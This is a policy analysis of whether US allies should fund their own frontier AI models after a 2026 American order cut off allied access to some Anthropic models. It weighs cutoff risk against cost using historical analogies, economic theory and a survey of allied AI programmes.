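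A material is also easier to replace than a computer. A chipmaker can test whether a new supplier's hydrogen fluoride is pure enough, then use it in the existing factory if it passes. A computer comes with software, and customers build up programs and skills around it. CII had to persuade buyers to move to a less familiar machine and bring those programs and skills with them. Nvidia's competitors have a similar problem with AI developers who have built their systems around Nvidia's software. Manufacturing the chips is harder still, because it takes advanced factories and hundreds of specialised inputs. Allies already make some of the most important inputs, so a group of them would start in a better position than China, but no single ally makes the whole system.

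Time helps only if the substitute improves faster than the original. Korean suppliers could reach the hydrogen fluoride purity that chip factories need because that requirement changes fairly slowly. CII had to match computers that kept improving. By the time it had the Iris 80, Control Data was selling the 7600, which the French weapons laboratory wanted instead. Huawei has the same problem, since it has to catch up with a company that keeps releasing better chips.

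An ally's restrictions may also end before a substitute has enough customers. The compromise that let the CEA's civil side buy American supercomputers was reached roughly two months before CII was founded. CII therefore lost a demanding customer that might otherwise have had to work with it on a large French machine. Japan relaxed some of its photoresist controls within six months, and South Korea's dependence on Japanese photoresist barely changed. Trade in hydrogen fluoride between the two countries stayed depressed for much longer, which gave Soulbrain and SK Materials time to establish themselves. Hydrogen fluoride was also easier to replace, so the length of the restriction can't explain the whole difference. But a government that pays for a substitute during a dispute should expect to keep supporting it after the original supplier returns.

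## When does the risk of a cutoff justify building one's own model?

In the week after the June order, politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal, a centrist candidate for the French presidency, and Geert Wilders of the Dutch far right joined calls for AI sovereignty, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). A frontier model of one's own is a very expensive kind of insurance, though. An ally should build one if the loss it can expect to avoid each year is larger than the yearly cost:

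(chance of a cutoff in a given year) × (its length in years) × (yearly value lost beyond the best fallback) × (share of that loss the home-made model would replace) > yearly cost of building

The fallback is whatever the ally could still use during the cutoff, such as an older American model or a downloaded open-weight one. The ally's own model makes up for the whole loss only if it is ready when the cutoff starts, is as capable as the withdrawn model, and has enough compute to serve everyone who needs it.

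### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a bloc of allies gains $250 billion a year from frontier AI and could build its own model for $125 billion a year, which is Leicht's rough estimate of $500 billion over four years, spread evenly. Suppose also that the model would replace everything the bloc lost in a cutoff.

| Length of cutoff | Loss with no fallback | Loss if the fallback keeps 80% of the value |
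|---|---|---|
| 18 days, as in June 2026 | $12 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Six months | $125 billion | $25 billion |
| One year | $250 billion | $50 billion |

If the bloc had no fallback and faced a 50% chance of an 18-day cutoff each year, its expected loss would be about $6 billion, a twentieth of the cost of building its own model. Building would break even only if the bloc faced a 50% chance of a year-long cutoff every year.

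With the 80% fallback, building never pays on these figures, because even a permanent cutoff would cost only $50 billion a year. The bloc would have to gain $625 billion a year from frontier AI for a permanent cutoff to cost as much as its own model.

The quality of the fallback therefore matters at least as much as the chance of a cutoff, which nobody can estimate well from one episode. For a cutoff like the one in June, the 80% figure may be too low, since other American models stayed available. An order covering every American developer would be much worse, because allies would then depend mostly on open-weight models and whatever compute they controlled.

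Brookings notes that near-frontier Chinese open-weight models cost very little to obtain, which weakens the commercial case for building another general-purpose model. But it expects some regulators and security services to reject Chinese technology in critical systems at any price. A bloc that switched to Chinese models after a cutoff might therefore keep 90% of the value of AI in office work but much less in critical systems such as power stations.

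Losses also don't rise steadily with time. A programmer can postpone some work for 18 days, but a bank under attack has to defend itself immediately. In a longer cutoff, the daily loss would probably fall because users would find substitutes.

### What the sum leaves out

The value of AI will probably grow. If the bloc's gain doubled every year, it would reach $1 trillion after two years, and a year-long cutoff would cost $200 billion even with the 80% fallback, which is more than the assumed cost of building. But staying at the frontier would probably also cost more by then. Since a project takes years to produce anything, a government has to decide well in advance, using forecasts of both figures.

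The value of military uses is hard to put in dollars. Ukraine's losses in March 2025 had little to do with the market price of satellite images, and an army that lost access to a model during a battle couldn't make up for it later. Armed forces need far less computing power to run a model than a whole economy does, but training a model for military use alone would still cost nearly as much as training one for the whole economy.

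The threat of a cutoff can also harm an ally that never loses access. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models a dominant country that threatens to withhold something foreigners need unless they make concessions, which can be payments, trade restrictions or political favours. Its power over them comes from how much worse off they would be without access. A bloc that would lose $50 billion from a year-long cutoff might give up almost that much each year to prevent one.

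Threats can therefore cost far more than the cutoffs that actually happen, but a government has no reason to concede more than the threatened cutoff would cost it. If a domestic model wouldn't pay for itself during a permanent cutoff, the threat of such a cutoff can't justify building it on economic grounds either.

Clayton and colleagues also find that a small alternative can remove a large part of this power. Reducing control of an input from 95% to 85% makes a large difference, because the extra 10% gives a medium-sized economy something to fall back on. For AI, this favours building some modest capacity outside American control over a full frontier project. The result may not fully apply to AI, though, because it depends on how well one input can replace another, and a frontier model can do some things that no number of copies of a weaker model can.

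Governments that paid for a frontier developer would also own it. Leicht compares this to Airbus, with the public taking the early risk and possibly selling part of the company later. Revenue from the model would offset some of the yearly cost. But Leicht thinks companies just behind the frontier see little business in being second best, and notes that xAI now rents computing power to Anthropic. The bloc's developer would probably be valuable only if its model reached the frontier and stayed there.

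A project that runs on American chips is itself exposed to an American cutoff. Leicht doubts that an administration willing to restrict models would let allies freely buy the chips needed to replace them. Chips already in allied data centres would keep running, so the project could cover a cutoff of weeks or months, but a cutoff that short would do too little damage to justify the project. In a cutoff lasting years, the project would fall behind for lack of new chips. Brookings suggests that allies build up joint stocks of advanced chips. This would help for a while, but the stocks would lose value as better chips came out.

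### The hold-up problem

Economists call the danger of relying on one supplier the *hold-up problem*. Once a customer has organised its business around a supplier, leaving becomes expensive and the supplier can demand better terms. *The holdup game* (2020) credits the modern use of the term to Victor Goldberg, who in 1976 described a firm that has several possible suppliers before it chooses where to build a plant, but depends on one afterwards.

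The standard example is Fisher Body, which made car bodies for General Motors. Klein (2009), in *Asset specificity and holdups*, explains that Fisher greatly expanded its plants in 1919 to serve GM. It couldn't easily have switched that capacity to another carmaker, so GM could have threatened to stop buying unless Fisher cut its prices. To reassure Fisher, GM had agreed beforehand to buy all its closed bodies from the company for ten years at a price based on cost.

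GM was then stuck with the contract's terms. In 1922 the company wanted Fisher to build new plants next to its own assembly lines. Fisher resisted until GM agreed to pay half the cost, and the unchanged price formula then gave Fisher much higher profits. In 1926 GM bought the 40% of Fisher it didn't already own.

An access agreement between governments could fail in the same way, because no contract covers every future event. GM solved its problem by buying the supplier. An ally can't buy an American AI developer if the US government objects, so the closest alternative is to build its own model.

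The economist Ronald Coase doubted that hold-ups mattered much, because a firm that exploits one customer puts its future business at risk. This reassures allies less than it would an ordinary customer, because the Commerce Department issued the June order and, unlike American developers, has no foreign sales to lose.

Carnegie (2014), in *States Held Hostage*, applies the idea to governments. A *political hold-up problem* occurs when a state passes up a productive investment because it would give another state more power to extract concessions. If allied hospitals and manufacturers avoid American AI for this reason, they lose some of its value every year, even if no cutoff comes, and the sum leaves out this loss too. Carnegie finds that World Trade Organization membership increases trade most between politically dissimilar states, by making hold-up harder. This suggests that states on good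 terms normally have less reason to fear hold-up by each other.

Washington asked allies for nothing in return for access, so the June order was not a hold-up in this sense. The theory also matters less where a company can switch to another developer's model with minor changes to its software, because that company is not very deeply committed to Anthropic. It is more committed to American developers as a group, and a single government has authority over all of them.

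### Weaponized interdependence and its critics

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how one government can gain this kind of authority without planning to. Companies looking for efficiency build networks around a few central hubs, such as SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international payments. A state with legal power over a hub can cut others off from it, which Farrell and Newman call the *chokepoint effect*, and collect information that passes through it, which they call the *panopticon effect*.

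A state that controls a hub also needs laws and agencies that let it use that control. In 2019 Farrell and Newman concluded that the United States could watch internet traffic but lacked the institutions to make its technology companies cut other countries off. The June letter to Anthropic gave officials a way to force such a cutoff for AI models, even if its legal basis was doubtful. The panopticon effect is also a reason for an ally to want its own model, because a foreign ministry's questions to an American service may reveal what the ministry is working on.

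AI models fit the theory only partly. A bank needs other banks to use the same payment network, but a company can use a French model no matter what its competitors use. An ally's main obstacle would therefore be the cost of building a good enough model, whereas with a rival to SWIFT it would have to persuade banks around the world to switch.

Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, argues that a hub is harder to displace in industries with huge fixed costs and easier to displace where new inventions can upset the market. AI has both features, so it is hard to say how long the American position will last.

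Drezner accepts that weaponized interdependence is real but thinks people apply the label far too widely. He also finds that using a hub as a weapon often works poorly. Russia got uneven results from using its gas pipelines this way. China withheld rare earths from Japan during a dispute in 2010, which weakened its ability to coerce others in the long run.

Farrell and Newman largely agree about the long-term danger. States stay in a network only while the benefits exceed the costs, and America's allies are among those best able to set up alternatives. A government that understood this would rarely cut off access, so insurance against a cutoff would be less valuable. The June order counts against this argument, because officials seem to have given little thought to how allies would respond.

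Another objection is that countries can harm one another by protecting themselves. In the simplest model by Clayton and colleagues, which concerns financial services, each country that leaves the dominant system makes it less useful for everyone else. Each government counts its own gain in security but ignores this effect. They all end up relying on national systems, and all would have been better off with neither the coercion nor the defences against it. A Bank for International Settlements summary, *A theory of economic coercion and fragmentation*, calls this a "fragmentation doom loop".

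With frontier AI, the most obvious waste would be several allies each paying to train a similar model. Farrell and Newman, who did the most to explain why states want to escape American networks, now seem at least as worried about the escape. *The Chokepoint Trap*, their November 2026 essay with Yeling Tan, predicts in its subtitle that the search for economic security will end in "geopolitical calamity".

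### How Britain regained access to American nuclear secrets

Britain's atomic bomb shows that an ally can build its own technology partly to regain access to the original supplier's. Britain and the United States pooled their atomic research under the Quebec Agreement of August 1943. In 1944, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed to continue full collaboration after the war. Brown writes in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* that Roosevelt never told anyone else in his government about the 1944 agreement.

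Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, known as the McMahon Act, which made passing on restricted atomic data, civil or military, punishable by death. Congress was putting the nuclear programme under civilian control, and news of a Soviet spy network in Canada had strengthened the opponents of sharing. As with the June order, hurting an ally was not the main purpose.

In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build an atomic bomb. The main economic ministers were not at the meeting. Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin said that Britain "could not afford to acquiesce in an American monopoly". The McMahon Act, which barred the US from sharing nuclear weapons information, was only part of the reason, since Britain had begun contingency plans for making plutonium in September 1945, almost a year before the Act became law. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific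 adviser, had opposed relying on the Americans as early as 1941, writing that however much he trusted his neighbour, he was "very much averse" to putting himself "completely at his mercy".

Britain could also bargain with its half of the uranium shipped from the Congo, which the American programme badly needed, and with the veto over American use of the bomb that the Quebec Agreement gave it. It later gave up the veto and helped increase the American uranium supply in return for technical information, but American officials were soon arguing over how much to share. In 1950 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British programme, was exposed as a Soviet spy, which ended whatever small chance there was of a joint programme. Britain got little for its uranium, and allies that hope to trade lithography machines or memory chips for AI access could also get little in return.

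Britain tested its first atomic bomb in October 1952, hoping to persuade Washington to cooperate. A month later the United States tested a thermonuclear device, which made earlier bombs "relatively obsolete", according to UK Defence Journal. Churchill's cabinet decided in 1954 to develop a hydrogen bomb, and Britain successfully tested one in November 1957.

By then Washington had a new reason to cooperate. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and American officials suddenly felt vulnerable to Soviet missiles. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan wrote to President Dwight Eisenhower to propose pooling their efforts. The following summer Congress allowed exchanges of weapons data with countries that had made substantial progress of their own. Only Britain qualified, according to a history quoted by Lowry (2018).

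The new arrangement was much more dependable than a verbal promise, though it wasn't a guarantee. The treaty text, the UK Government's *Co-operation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defence Purposes* (1958), still let either government withhold anything it judged an unreasonable risk to share. But ending the exchange of information altogether required a year's notice, and the exchange would run for at least ten years unless both governments agreed to stop. By contrast, Fable 5's users lost access within about five hours of the June order. *The Shifting Dynamics of UK-US Nuclear Weapons Cooperation* (2024) reports that cooperation has fluctuated since 1958 and that the two governments were amending the agreement to make it indefinite.

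Building the bomb made Britain eligible for nuclear cooperation with the United States, but Sputnik probably did more to make Washington want to cooperate. The process still took 12 years. France also built its own bomb, but that didn't settle its dispute with Washington over NATO command or get its weapons laboratory an American supercomputer in 1965.

An allied frontier model might help as Britain's bomb did, by giving Washington less reason to withhold capabilities the ally already had. But it wouldn't remove the fear of leaks. Spies like Fuchs made American officials less willing to share with Britain even as its programme advanced, and suspicion of a South Korean company's links to China has already caused trouble over Mythos.

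### How frontier AI differs from the earlier cases

| Capability | How quickly it becomes outdated | Cost to the ally | Other sources | Usefulness of an inferior version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation | Slowly | About $14 billion for Galileo, on the higher auditors' figure | Russia at first, others later | High, if at least four satellites work |
| Satellite images | Slowly for many uses | A few hundred million euros for a small system | Foreign governments and companies | High for checking claims, lower in battle |
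| Chip materials | Fairly slowly | More production by existing chemical companies | Several for hydrogen fluoride, few for photoresist | Very low if the material isn't pure enough |
| Large computers in the 1960s | Within a few years | Several hundred million francs over five years for CII | Mostly other American companies | Fairly high, with slower calculations |
| Atomic weapons | Quickly in the 1950s | Heavy for Britain's post-war economy | American protection | High, because even an older bomb can deter |
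| Frontier AI | Within months | $125 billion a year in the example | Other American models and open-weight models | High for routine work, uncertain in cyber conflict |

The biggest difference is that the ally would have to spend the money again much sooner. Europe can use a Galileo satellite for years, but Leicht expects a new frontier model to help for only about three months before the developer needs a better one. One year of the AI project in the example would cost almost nine times as much as the whole Galileo programme on the higher figure.

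AI users also have more choice than France did when it wanted a large computer, because they can already download capable models. A new allied model would have to be much better than these, or much easier to trust, to justify its cost as insurance.

An older model can still translate a contract or summarise a meeting well. It is less useful for cybersecurity, because a defender may need to find a flaw before an attacker with a better model does. Britain's first atomic bomb, by contrast, could destroy a city even if the Soviet Union had a more powerful one.

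This difference matters for a *fast-follower*, a developer that aims to stay a few months behind the frontier at much lower cost. Leicht thinks a fast-follower would be poor insurance against a cutoff. If the United States keeps the best models to itself and they are decisive, a slightly older model won't help much. If access remains open, an ally can save money by importing the best models.

He is right about the extremes, but many plausible cutoffs lie between them. A follower that kept 80% of the value would be very useful during a six-month cutoff, and it would leave an ally less exposed to threats. It is harder to justify a government paying for one when open-weight models already offer much of the same protection. The best reasons are that the government doesn't trust the Chinese ones in sensitive systems, or fears that their developers will stop publishing new versions.

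Leicht expects that following the frontier will also get harder if the best models disappear from public view, because followers could no longer study their performance or train on their answers. If the fallback then kept only 30% of the value, a year-long cutoff would cost the bloc in the example $175 billion. That is more than the cost of a year of building, but with a 50% chance of such a cutoff, the expected loss would still be only about $88 billion.

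## Are allied states building frontier models because of the risk?

Allied governments were already funding their own AI projects before the June order, partly because they feared depending on American suppliers. The cutoff gave them a concrete example of what they feared. So far it has led to many speeches and some diplomacy, but there is little sign that it has led governments to spend much more on models. No ally has yet built a model that matches the best American ones.

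### What allies are funding

Several of these programmes have "frontier" in their name, but they have quite different aims.

| Programme | Money or computing power | Intended result | Key dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Grand Challenge, EU | Up to 2.5% of the EU's shared supercomputer capacity for a year | An open general-purpose model in 24 languages | Opened February 2026; EUROPA won in June |
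| European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), seven EU states and the Commission | Over €1 billion at first | Research on new kinds of AI | Launched 2 December 2026; work due to start in spring 2027 |
| Next Frontier AI, Germany | €125 million | Up to three new labs | Announced December 2025; winners due autumn 2028 |
| AI gigafactories, EU | Up to €10 billion of public money, plus a hoped-for €20 billion from investors | Up to seven large data centres | Announced February 2025; tender opened July 2026 |
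| IPCEI-AI, 19 EU states | Over €10 billion | AI for industry | Launched September 2026 |
| Noetra, Japan | 44 investors; about 27,500 Nvidia chips | Models for robots and industry | Cluster still at the planning stage in September 2026 |
| Sovereign AI Foundation Model project, South Korea | Public support for competing groups of companies | Korean foundation models | Already producing models in early 2026 |
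| Mistral, France | $2 billion funding round | Open-weight models and European hosting | September 2025 |
| Cohere and Aleph Alpha, Canada and Germany | $600 million from Schwarz Group | An alternative to American and Chinese suppliers | April 2026 |
| Sovereign Technology Alliance, Canada and Germany | No budget announced | Cooperation on compute, research and skills | February 2026 |
| AI hardware plan, Britain | £1.1 billion | A supercomputer and support for chip companies | Announced 8 June 2026; supercomputer due 2030 |

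The Grand Challenge comes closest to a government order for a frontier model. According to the European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026), the winner had to propose a model equivalent to at least 400 billion parameters that would outperform state-of-the-art systems "on a range of relevant tasks". A model could meet the performance target by handling Estonian or Maltese better than American models do, even if it were much worse at programming.

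The Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium under the Italian company Domyn. Its model will be open and will work in all 24 official EU languages, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation* (2026). EUROPA therefore looks more like a large project for language coverage and public-sector use than an attempt to match the best American models at everything. It also resembles an older European project, OpenEuroLLM, which announced in December 2025 that it had received more than 10 million GPU hours on four EU supercomputers (OpenEuroLLM, 2025). That is roughly 1,100 AI chips running for a year.

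Two other programmes aim to reach the frontier by a different route. According to The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition*, SPRIND, Germany's agency for breakthrough innovation, told applicants to its Next Frontier AI contest not to try to catch up with OpenAI. Each team had to propose a method at least ten times better on some important measure, such as how much data or energy a model needs. Jano Costard, who runs the agency's contests, said that copying what the leading labs did five years ago would leave Europe "five years behind".

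Ten teams in the contest each get up to €3 million until February 2027, up to six then get another €8 million each, and up to three finalists get €15.5 million more (SPRIND, 2026). The agency will then help the winners raise €1 billion each. The teams come from Germany, Britain, Switzerland, France and Italy, and their projects include AI for robots, systems that keep learning as they are used, and a model trained on the weights of other models. Most of these projects are unlikely to succeed, which makes sense for a research contest but less sense for a government worried about losing access to American AI next year.

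EFAI is also mainly a research project, and will study new designs such as *world models*, which learn how the physical world behaves. The Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) lists its founders as Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the Commission. They will combine time on public computers with private investment. Private partners have promised €800 million over five years, an average of €160 million a year, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) puts the computing time at 100 million GPU hours a year. That is equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously, fewer than half as many as Noetra plans to install.

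The closest to fast-followers are Mistral, Cohere and the South Korean developers, which already make models. Mistral sells itself as an alternative to American suppliers and publishes open-weight models, which customers can run offline. The Dutch lithography company ASML led Mistral's $2 billion funding round in September 2025 (Goldman 2026, *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers*). But Brookings points out that Mistral increasingly relies on Nvidia's hardware and on Microsoft's financing and customers. Part of Mistral's business now also depends on other companies' models, which it hosts.

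Japan is pursuing a narrower goal through Noetra, which wants to build models that can work with machines in factories, hospitals and power systems, where Japanese companies have decades of operating data. Its investors include MUFG Bank, and Sony, Honda, NEC and SoftBank are taking part in the research. A model for controlling robots couldn't simply replace an American chatbot if a Japanese office lost access to it.

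The rest of the money mostly buys infrastructure or supports industry. IPCEI-AI is an *Important Project of Common European Interest*, an arrangement that lets EU governments subsidise an industry together. *Europe's billion-euro offensive* (Krempl, 2026) reports that more than €10 billion should go into European industrial technologies. Britain's plan pays for a computer and its chips. A government needs compute to train or run a large model, but it can also use it for weather forecasts, drug research or American open-weight models.

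### Which plans came before the order?

Most of the programmes began before the cutoff, as the dates in the table show. Britain announced its hardware plan only four days before. EUROPA won the Commission's contest a week after the cutoff, but the Commission had opened the contest in February and had already set the 400-billion-parameter minimum. When the result came out, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said that EUROPA would strengthen Europe's "openness, trust and strategic autonomy" and did not mention the cutoff.

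A programme can respond to the risk of losing access before the loss happens. In December 2025, SPRIND's *Leapfrogging our way to European sovereignty in AI* (2025) warned that Europe risked deeper "strategic dependence" if it did not train its own models. Two months later, Canada and Germany launched their alliance partly to reduce "strategic technology dependencies", according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). Less than three weeks before the order, TechCentral.ie's *Germany allocates €125m to pan-European AI lab effort* (2026) described growing concern among European officials about foreign AI companies.

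The EU also presented a package of technology laws and strategies in early June, covering chips, cloud computing, open-source software and energy. It included a framework for assessing how sovereign a cloud service is. Virkkunen said Europe wanted to avoid risky dependence on any single supplier, company or foreign country, according to Yicai's *美国封锁Anthropic部分模型境外访问，盟友加快AI主权布局* (2026). European politicians said much the same after the cutoff.

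Fear of dependence helped to start these programmes, and officials felt it before the June order. But a minister who talks about "dependence" may be worried about a sudden shutdown, rising prices, foreign access to data or profits going abroad. The announcements rarely distinguish the first of these, which is the risk of a cutoff, from the others.

### What changed after June?

If the cutoff had a large effect on spending, existing programmes should have become bigger or faster. Germany's contest is the easiest to check because SPRIND described it before and after the cutoff. In December 2025, the plan was for €125 million in funding, ten teams starting in July 2026, and up to three winners in autumn 2028. When the agency announced the teams on 17 July, five weeks after the cutoff, the funding, the schedule, and the numbers of teams and winners were unchanged.

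The gigafactory programme did not clearly grow either. The EU opened its tender on 30 July (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026), and 18 member states had signed up to buy the machines jointly. Up to four projects could each receive as much as €500 million from the EU, according to eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories*. Most of the €30 billion total is money the Commission hopes investors will provide. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, counts only about €1 billion as committed and notes that the chips will still be American. Brookings says the public contribution has shrunk since the Commission first announced the programme in February 2025.

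The cutoff is more likely to have helped EFAI than any other programme. France, Germany and the Commission announced a very similar project, the European Frontier AI initiative, in November 2025. It was also going to be a non-profit lab with public and private money, and its priorities included world models, so EFAI is probably the same project under a new name. By January the initiative had the support of 30 leading researchers and was due to launch in late March (Bertuzzi, 2026, *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers*). In February its funding, location and leadership were still undecided (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*).

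EFAI missed the March date and launched in December, with seven member states and more than €1 billion. The cutoff may well have persuaded some of the five new governments to join, or made companies more willing to pay. But the organisers may simply have needed another eight months to settle the questions that were open in February. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the project's aim as less reliance on American and Chinese providers, which could equally have been its aim in 2025. Even if the June order explains all of the growth in membership, it did not produce a lab quickly, since EFAI should start work almost a year after the cutoff.

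IPCEI-AI, which 19 governments launched in September, was a larger new commitment. An agreement among so many governments takes a long time to prepare, so officials had probably done much of the work before June. The project also focuses on industry, which makes it a poor response to the loss of a general-purpose model.

Politicians used the cutoff to argue for independence. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, warned that a country that depends on others for technology can be "unplugged overnight" (The News International, *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?*, 2026). Five days after the order, France and Germany called for European AI sovereignty at the VivaTech trade fair in Paris (Euronews, *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech*, 2026). Carney compared the reliance on a few models to the links between banks that spread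 the 2008 financial crisis. He wanted more redundancy and variety, which Canada could get by buying from several developers, without building a frontier model.

Governments often responded by trying to regain access or make it more secure. Starmer's AI adviser, Jade Leung, coordinated talks between Britain, the United States and Anthropic. The British government expected the United States to move to more finely graded controls and wanted to be on any future list of approved countries.

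At the end of June, Austria urged the EU to explore hosting Anthropic inside the bloc, citing the American restrictions (Stanciuc, 2026, *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe*). This is the clearest case of a government making a new proposal because of the cutoff, but the proposal was to move a supplier, not to build a model. It would be hard to carry out if the US government objected, because moving the model weights to Europe would be an export that it could forbid.

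The EU also joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain partnership, in late June, although France had opposed joining at first. Governments determined to free themselves from American technology would hardly have joined it that month, but membership doesn't stop them from building their own technology.

Still, six months is a short time to change public budgets. The EU's next long-term budget runs from 2028 to 2034 and needs the agreement of every member state. Europe took more than seven years to get from its first proposals on satellite navigation to approving funding for Galileo's development. The lack of a large new model programme by December 2026 is therefore good evidence of the immediate response, but only weak evidence of what allies will have built by 2030.

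### Other reasons to build

Industrial policy explains at least as much of this spending as insurance against losing American models does. At a Paris summit in early December, eight European companies, including Mistral, Airbus and BMW, promised to work together on AI projects that could generate up to €150 billion a year, according to Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators summit* (2026). Macron told the summit that Europeans had "no other choice" than to accelerate and could win the race, as Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* reported. His argument is about growth and prestige, and it would apply even if Washington promised never to restrict a model again.

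Researchers and investors have their own reasons to support public labs. Bertuzzi reported that the planned European lab was meant to attract top scientists, fill a gap in early research and produce new companies. These benefits don't depend on a cutoff either, which may make such a lab easier to fund than one built only as insurance. A government can point to jobs and discoveries even if access to American models never fails.

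Language is a more specific motive. American companies have good commercial reasons to make their models work well in French or German, but less reason to spend much on languages with few speakers. EUROPA has to cover all 24 official EU languages. Public offices would benefit from that coverage even if they had reliable access to every American model, and providing it doesn't require the most capable model.

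Another motive is control of data. Germany's armed forces rejected contracts with Palantir, an American data-analysis company, because they were concerned about who would control their data, according to The News International. The newspaper presents this as part of a broader turn away from American technology. But the armed forces could keep control of their data by running any suitable open-weight model on their own machines, so this concern is a stronger reason for local computing than for training a new frontier model. Mistral benefits from the concern because customers can run its models on their own machines.

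Allies had also lost trust in Washington over disputes unrelated to AI. Goldman wrote in April that many of them had felt since Trump's re-election that American interests no longer matched their own. They had faced American tariffs, and in January Yicai carried a report that pressure to sell Greenland was making people question the long-term stability of relations between the United States and Europe. Neither dispute cut off access to AI models, but both made it easier to imagine that a future dispute might.

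These motives overlap, so giving each one a percentage would be a mistake. A useful test is which projects a government would drop if it were certain of permanent access to American models. Noetra and IPCEI-AI would probably survive, because they are meant to make manufacturers more competitive. EUROPA would still have the purpose of supporting its languages. Mistral would lose one of its best selling points, and the case for the Canadian–German alliance would be much weaker.

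### What the EU's experts advised

The European Commission's AI Office asked more than 100 experts how Europe could build frontier models and strengthen its ability to access, choose and control any frontier model. The office published their findings on 15 July in *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (European Commission, 2026), but the experts had first met in April, so their advice mostly reflects worries from before the cutoff. It is not the Commission's official position.

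The experts thought private investors would have to lead the building of frontier models, as they do elsewhere. They wanted the EU to start by removing obstacles, and to prioritise computing infrastructure and the electricity to run it for the next two years. Companies also need investors who will pay for rapid growth, clearer rules on using copyrighted and personal data for training, and help attracting and keeping skilled people. Only some of the experts wanted governments to add a few risky bets on areas where Europe might lead. Germany's contest and EFAI fit that recommendation fairly well, and the gigafactories fit the one on computing infrastructure.

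They called models behind the frontier "an imperfect substitute" for frontier models. They wanted the EU to identify its leverage, including its large market, its regulations and its position in parts of the supply chain, and use it to secure better access. They also suggested working with trusted partners that have the same problem. Canada, Japan and South Korea would be obvious choices.

The two halves of this advice conflict when money is short. If models behind the frontier are a poor substitute, Europe would still need to negotiate with Washington even with a project like EUROPA, and the EU might do better to focus on those talks. But a government with no developers of its own has less bargaining power and fewer people who can judge what it is being offered. Some of the experts came from European AI developers, industry and investors, who stand to gain from public spending on AI. This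 is a reason to treat their call for urgency with some caution, but it makes their emphasis on access more persuasive, because many of them would earn more if Europe built its own models.

The experts thought the next one or two years could be decisive, but the published plans are slower. SPRIND won't choose its winners until autumn 2028, and Britain's new supercomputer won't open to researchers until 2030.

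### What allies have duplicated so far

South Korea has the strongest record among the government programmes. According to Brookings, its science ministry reports that Epoch AI added four Korean models from the first half of 2026 to its list of notable models. For 2025 the ministry counts eight notable Korean models, against 35 from China and 59 from the United States. A notable model is not necessarily a frontier model, and Brookings judges that the Korean ones are not as good as the best American or Chinese models. Still, South Korea has duplicated much ordinary AI capability with far fewer resources, and it began doing so before June.

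The largest sums for new European labs have come from private investors. AMI Labs in Paris raised over $1 billion, and in London, Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion and Recursive Superintelligence raised $650 million. The combined total is nearly 20 times the budget of Germany's contest. According to SPRIND's July announcement, the three companies raised the money months earlier, so the cutoff probably didn't prompt the investments. These companies also don't automatically give a government sovereign AI, because a private lab can sell itself to an American buyer or move its work abroad.

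The public programmes that officials most often call "frontier" have produced less so far. EUROPA has won computing time but has not released a model, and EFAI has not started work. The winning bidders for the gigafactories will still have to build them and buy the chips. If an American order cut off every hosted American model this winter, allies that wanted a replacement that was neither American nor Chinese would depend mainly on Mistral, Cohere and the South Korean developers. All of these developers were already building models before Washington cut off access to any.

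## Could an allied project reach the frontier?

A group of rich democracies could probably find enough electricity and researchers to build a frontier model, and could afford it if their governments were willing. They would have much more trouble getting the chips without American permission. In a June 2026 essay written days after the cutoff, Leicht works through the requirements and estimates a cost of about $500 billion over four years. He expects some readers to take the estimate as a plan and others as proof that no government would ever try. He predicts that the project won't happen, because treasuries would have to stake their finances on something they still consider speculative.

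### What the $500 billion would buy

| Item | Leicht's estimate over four years | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion | About 3 million Blackwell-class chips, using 5–6 gigawatts |
| Political support | $80 billion | Electricity subsidies, payments to host regions and similar |
| Staff | $65 billion | Just over 3,000 people, including compensation for shares they give up |
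| Existing AI companies | $25 billion | The most useful half or so of the allied AI sector |
| Temporary computing | $25 billion | Public supercomputers and rented chips until the data centres open |
| Power supply | $13 billion | Electricity, grid improvements and new generation |
| Foreign AI agents | $3 billion | The first 18 months of use |

The items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion. Leicht makes clear that most are guesses. He writes that he is no expert on chips or data centres and that his numbers "might be off by a lot", though he is fairly confident about the order of magnitude. For the chips, he assumed the project would need about as much computing power as one major American lab had scheduled. The project would serve fewer customers than the lab but might do more research.

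Three million Blackwell chips, a recent generation of Nvidia's AI chips, would need roughly the output of five or six large nuclear reactors. Leicht would spread the data centres among places with available power, such as Scandinavia, Spain, France and Australia. He points out that Germany, which is not known for building quickly, built terminals for liquefied gas within ten months during the 2022 energy crisis.

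His $3 billion for electricity looks low, because at $60 per megawatt-hour it would run the full set of data centres for only about a year. Electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States and China, according to a European Commission report cited in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026). But another $10 billion for power would raise the total by only 2%.

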